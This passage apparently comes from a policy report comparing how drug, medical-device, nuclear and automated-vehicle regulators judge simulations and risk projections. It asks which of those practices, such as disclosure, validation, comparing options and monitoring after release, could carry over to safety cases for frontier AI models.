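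The FDA had applied similar principles to medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Both documents draw on an engineering standard for judging simulations of devices. Under the device guidance, a company assesses whether its plan would make the simulation credible enough before gathering evidence, then reassesses credibility once it has the results. The guidance also separates calibration from validation. A simulation's match with the data used to tune it is much weaker evidence of credibility than a match with new data.

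The device guidance covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms, such as models of blood flow through a heart valve. It does not cover purely statistical or machine-learning models, so it would not cover a trend line for AI scores. M15 covers machine learning, but it also calls for a model's structure to agree with what scientists know about the drug and the disease.

In one of the best-known successes in this field, the FDA in 2008 accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers could test the software on several hundred virtual patients and then move to human trials, which would reveal any serious error under medical supervision. The simulator had a large influence on whether human trials could begin, but little on the final decision to approve a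 device. Its developers later found that it represented low blood sugar poorly and revised it in 2013. AI developers could copy this arrangement by using a simulation of misuse to decide whether an AI model is ready for a small trial release, and then using the results of that trial to decide on a wider one.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the probability of accidents. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. They then multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in a melted core.

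Suppose a leak occurs once in 100 years at a reactor, and either of two pumps can supply enough water to keep the core cool. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000. The reactor should then melt down from this cause once in a million years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a fire in the cables, both fail about one time in 900. The meltdown rate becomes about eleven times as high, although each pump is as reliable as before. It is easy to make the same error by assuming that two safeguards on an AI model fail independently, when a single jailbreak might get past both.

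The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first large probabilistic assessment of reactor risk. It estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year, with an upper estimate of about 1 in 3,300. The executive summary compared the public's risk from 100 reactors to the risk from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power quoted it widely.

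Critics disputed the figures, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group reported in 1978 that the basic method was sound and useful, but it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. It also found the study so hard to follow that reviewers struggled to trace the calculations, and thought the study's summary described the contents badly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

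Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. If the yearly chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor, the chance of at least one by then was about 2.5%. At the upper estimate, it was about 14%. The accident was therefore more than five times as likely under the upper estimate, which makes it evidence for that estimate, but one event can't establish a rate.

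After the accident at Three Mile Island, the study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident began with a routine fault in the water supply, which led to a leak through a stuck valve. Operators then misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

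The commission eventually returned to the method, and its 1995 policy statement called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as far as the quality of the methods and data allowed. The results were to complement the older engineering rules and "defence in depth", the practice of building several layers of protection in case one fails. The commission also wanted assessments to be as realistic as practicable and appropriate supporting data to be publicly available for review. Under this policy, a model's output can inform a decision, but a plant still needs a containment building even if its calculated risk is low.

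Later guidance set out a more specific use for the outputs. When a plant's owner proposes a change, such as testing a pump less often, the commission looks mainly at how much the change would raise the calculated risk of core damage. A mistake that affects the calculation equally before and after the change will mostly cancel out. The method is well suited to this comparison, but it can't reveal a danger that the engineers left out or badly underestimated. In 2011 a tsunami higher than the defences at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant flooded most of its backup power equipment at once, and three cores melted.

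### Automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles have the newest rules and the ones closest to AI safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards established a global technical regulation on automated driving. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom were among those that voted for it, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record. The forum also adopted a parallel UN Regulation with the same technical content.

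The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include EU members and Japan, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The global technical regulation is instead a template that each country must turn into its own law. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving when the drafts went to a vote, and in July it began work on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the UN Regulation because countries normally have six months to object to a new one.

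A manufacturer must use a safety case to show that its automated driving system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. An approval authority or other assessor reviews the safety case, which must combine evidence from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft rules relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

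Simulation is necessary because road tests alone would take too long. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system was no worse. A major software update could make much of that data out of date.

The new rules admit simulation results but regulate the tools that produce them. A late amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, required manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an authority can judge whether a simulation is suitable and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that manufacturers must estimate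 numerical errors and explain any difference between simulated and real results. London works for a company that sells simulation software, and so has an interest, but notes that the draft set no fixed level of realism. The quality of a simulation only has to match the risk of the decision, much as in M15.

Nobody can yet say how well these rules work, but an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of event they must cover. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A simulation can reproduce such an accident very well, but only if somebody has thought to include it. The UN rules address this problem by requiring regulators to audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios, and manufacturers to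 record safety data on the road and report serious events.

Elsewhere in vehicle law, regulators remain cautious about letting simulation replace physical tests. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled issues in recent UN talks about making virtual tests an optional alternative. AI regulators are therefore unlikely to find settled answers on these issues in the car industry.

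### Which conditions transfer to frontier AI

Projections in these fields work best when scientists understand the mechanism, can repeat the trial many times, expect the system to stay much the same and can see the data. AI projections vary in how well they meet these conditions. Estimating how often a fixed AI model will fail over millions of uses is similar to estimating a drug's side effects. Forecasting what new tools will add over a year is much harder.

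| Projection | Known mechanism | Repeated trials | Stability | Regulator's access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of air pollution | Mostly | Many measurements | Fairly stable | Good, since the agency usually chooses the model |
| Drug dose | Partly | Many patients | Stable | Good, including code |
| Reactor accident | Well understood for equipment, less so for people | Many for pumps, very few for core melts | Slow, controlled changes | Good |
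| Automated driving | Well understood for the car, less so for its software | Many miles, few deaths | Changes with each software update | Good under the new rules |
| Failures of a fixed AI model | Poorly understood | Thousands of cheap tests | Stable until users or attackers adapt | Depends on the law |
| An AI model's score with next year's tools | No settled theory | A few years of data | Changes within months | Depends on the law, and no one has next year's data |

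Regulators could adopt the disclosure rules for AI almost unchanged. An AI developer can state its question and context of use, write its plan in advance, and give the regulator its data and code as easily as a drug company can. It can also list the limits of its projection model, as vehicle manufacturers must. Some of this is already in the EU Code. Drug companies also have valuable secrets and still show regulators their data in confidence, which weakens the objection that disclosure would expose AI developers' secrets. The nuclear commission's preference for public data is harder to copy when the data include a suite of dangerous tasks.

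The requirement to validate a model against independent data transfers less well. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of a developer's forecasts are too low by more than its safety margin. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 60 independent forecasts without such a miss. A drug company can compare a model's predictions with measurements from 60 patients in a single trial. A developer that made ten one-year forecasts each year would need about seven years to make them all and see the results. Even then the forecasts wouldn't be independent, since one change in the pace of progress could make all ten of a year's forecasts wrong. The wait would be much shorter for one-month forecasts, which is a reason to approve AI models for short periods.

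A regulator could still borrow the nuclear practice of comparing options. In the earlier risk model, the AI model added between £4 million and £40 million of expected harm a year, depending on how many people attempted an attack. If one safeguard would stop 80% of the added attacks and another would stop 50%, the first is better whatever the number of attempts, so the regulator can choose between them without trusting the estimate of total harm. It can't use the same calculation to decide whether the remaining £0.8 million to £8 million a year is acceptable, because that amount depends on the uncertain number of attempts.

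The idea of an application niche, meaning the conditions a model is suited to, also carries over to AI forecasting, and AI regulators may need to apply it more strictly than American courts do. Air behaves differently over a lake than over flat land, but it will behave in much the same way next year. An AI forecasting method can become unsuitable even if its use stays the same, because conditions can change, as when companies begin to use AI to speed up their own research. A developer would therefore have to show that its method still suits current conditions each time it renewed a safety case.

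Monitoring after release is the condition from vehicle regulation that AI most needs. Crashes are usually visible, and a manufacturer can compare them with what its simulations predicted, but misuse of an AI model may leave no public trace, and a developer can't monitor copies of a model once it has published the weights. A developer that runs the model itself could report each quarter how often users attempted misuse and how often its safeguards failed, next to the rates it projected before release.
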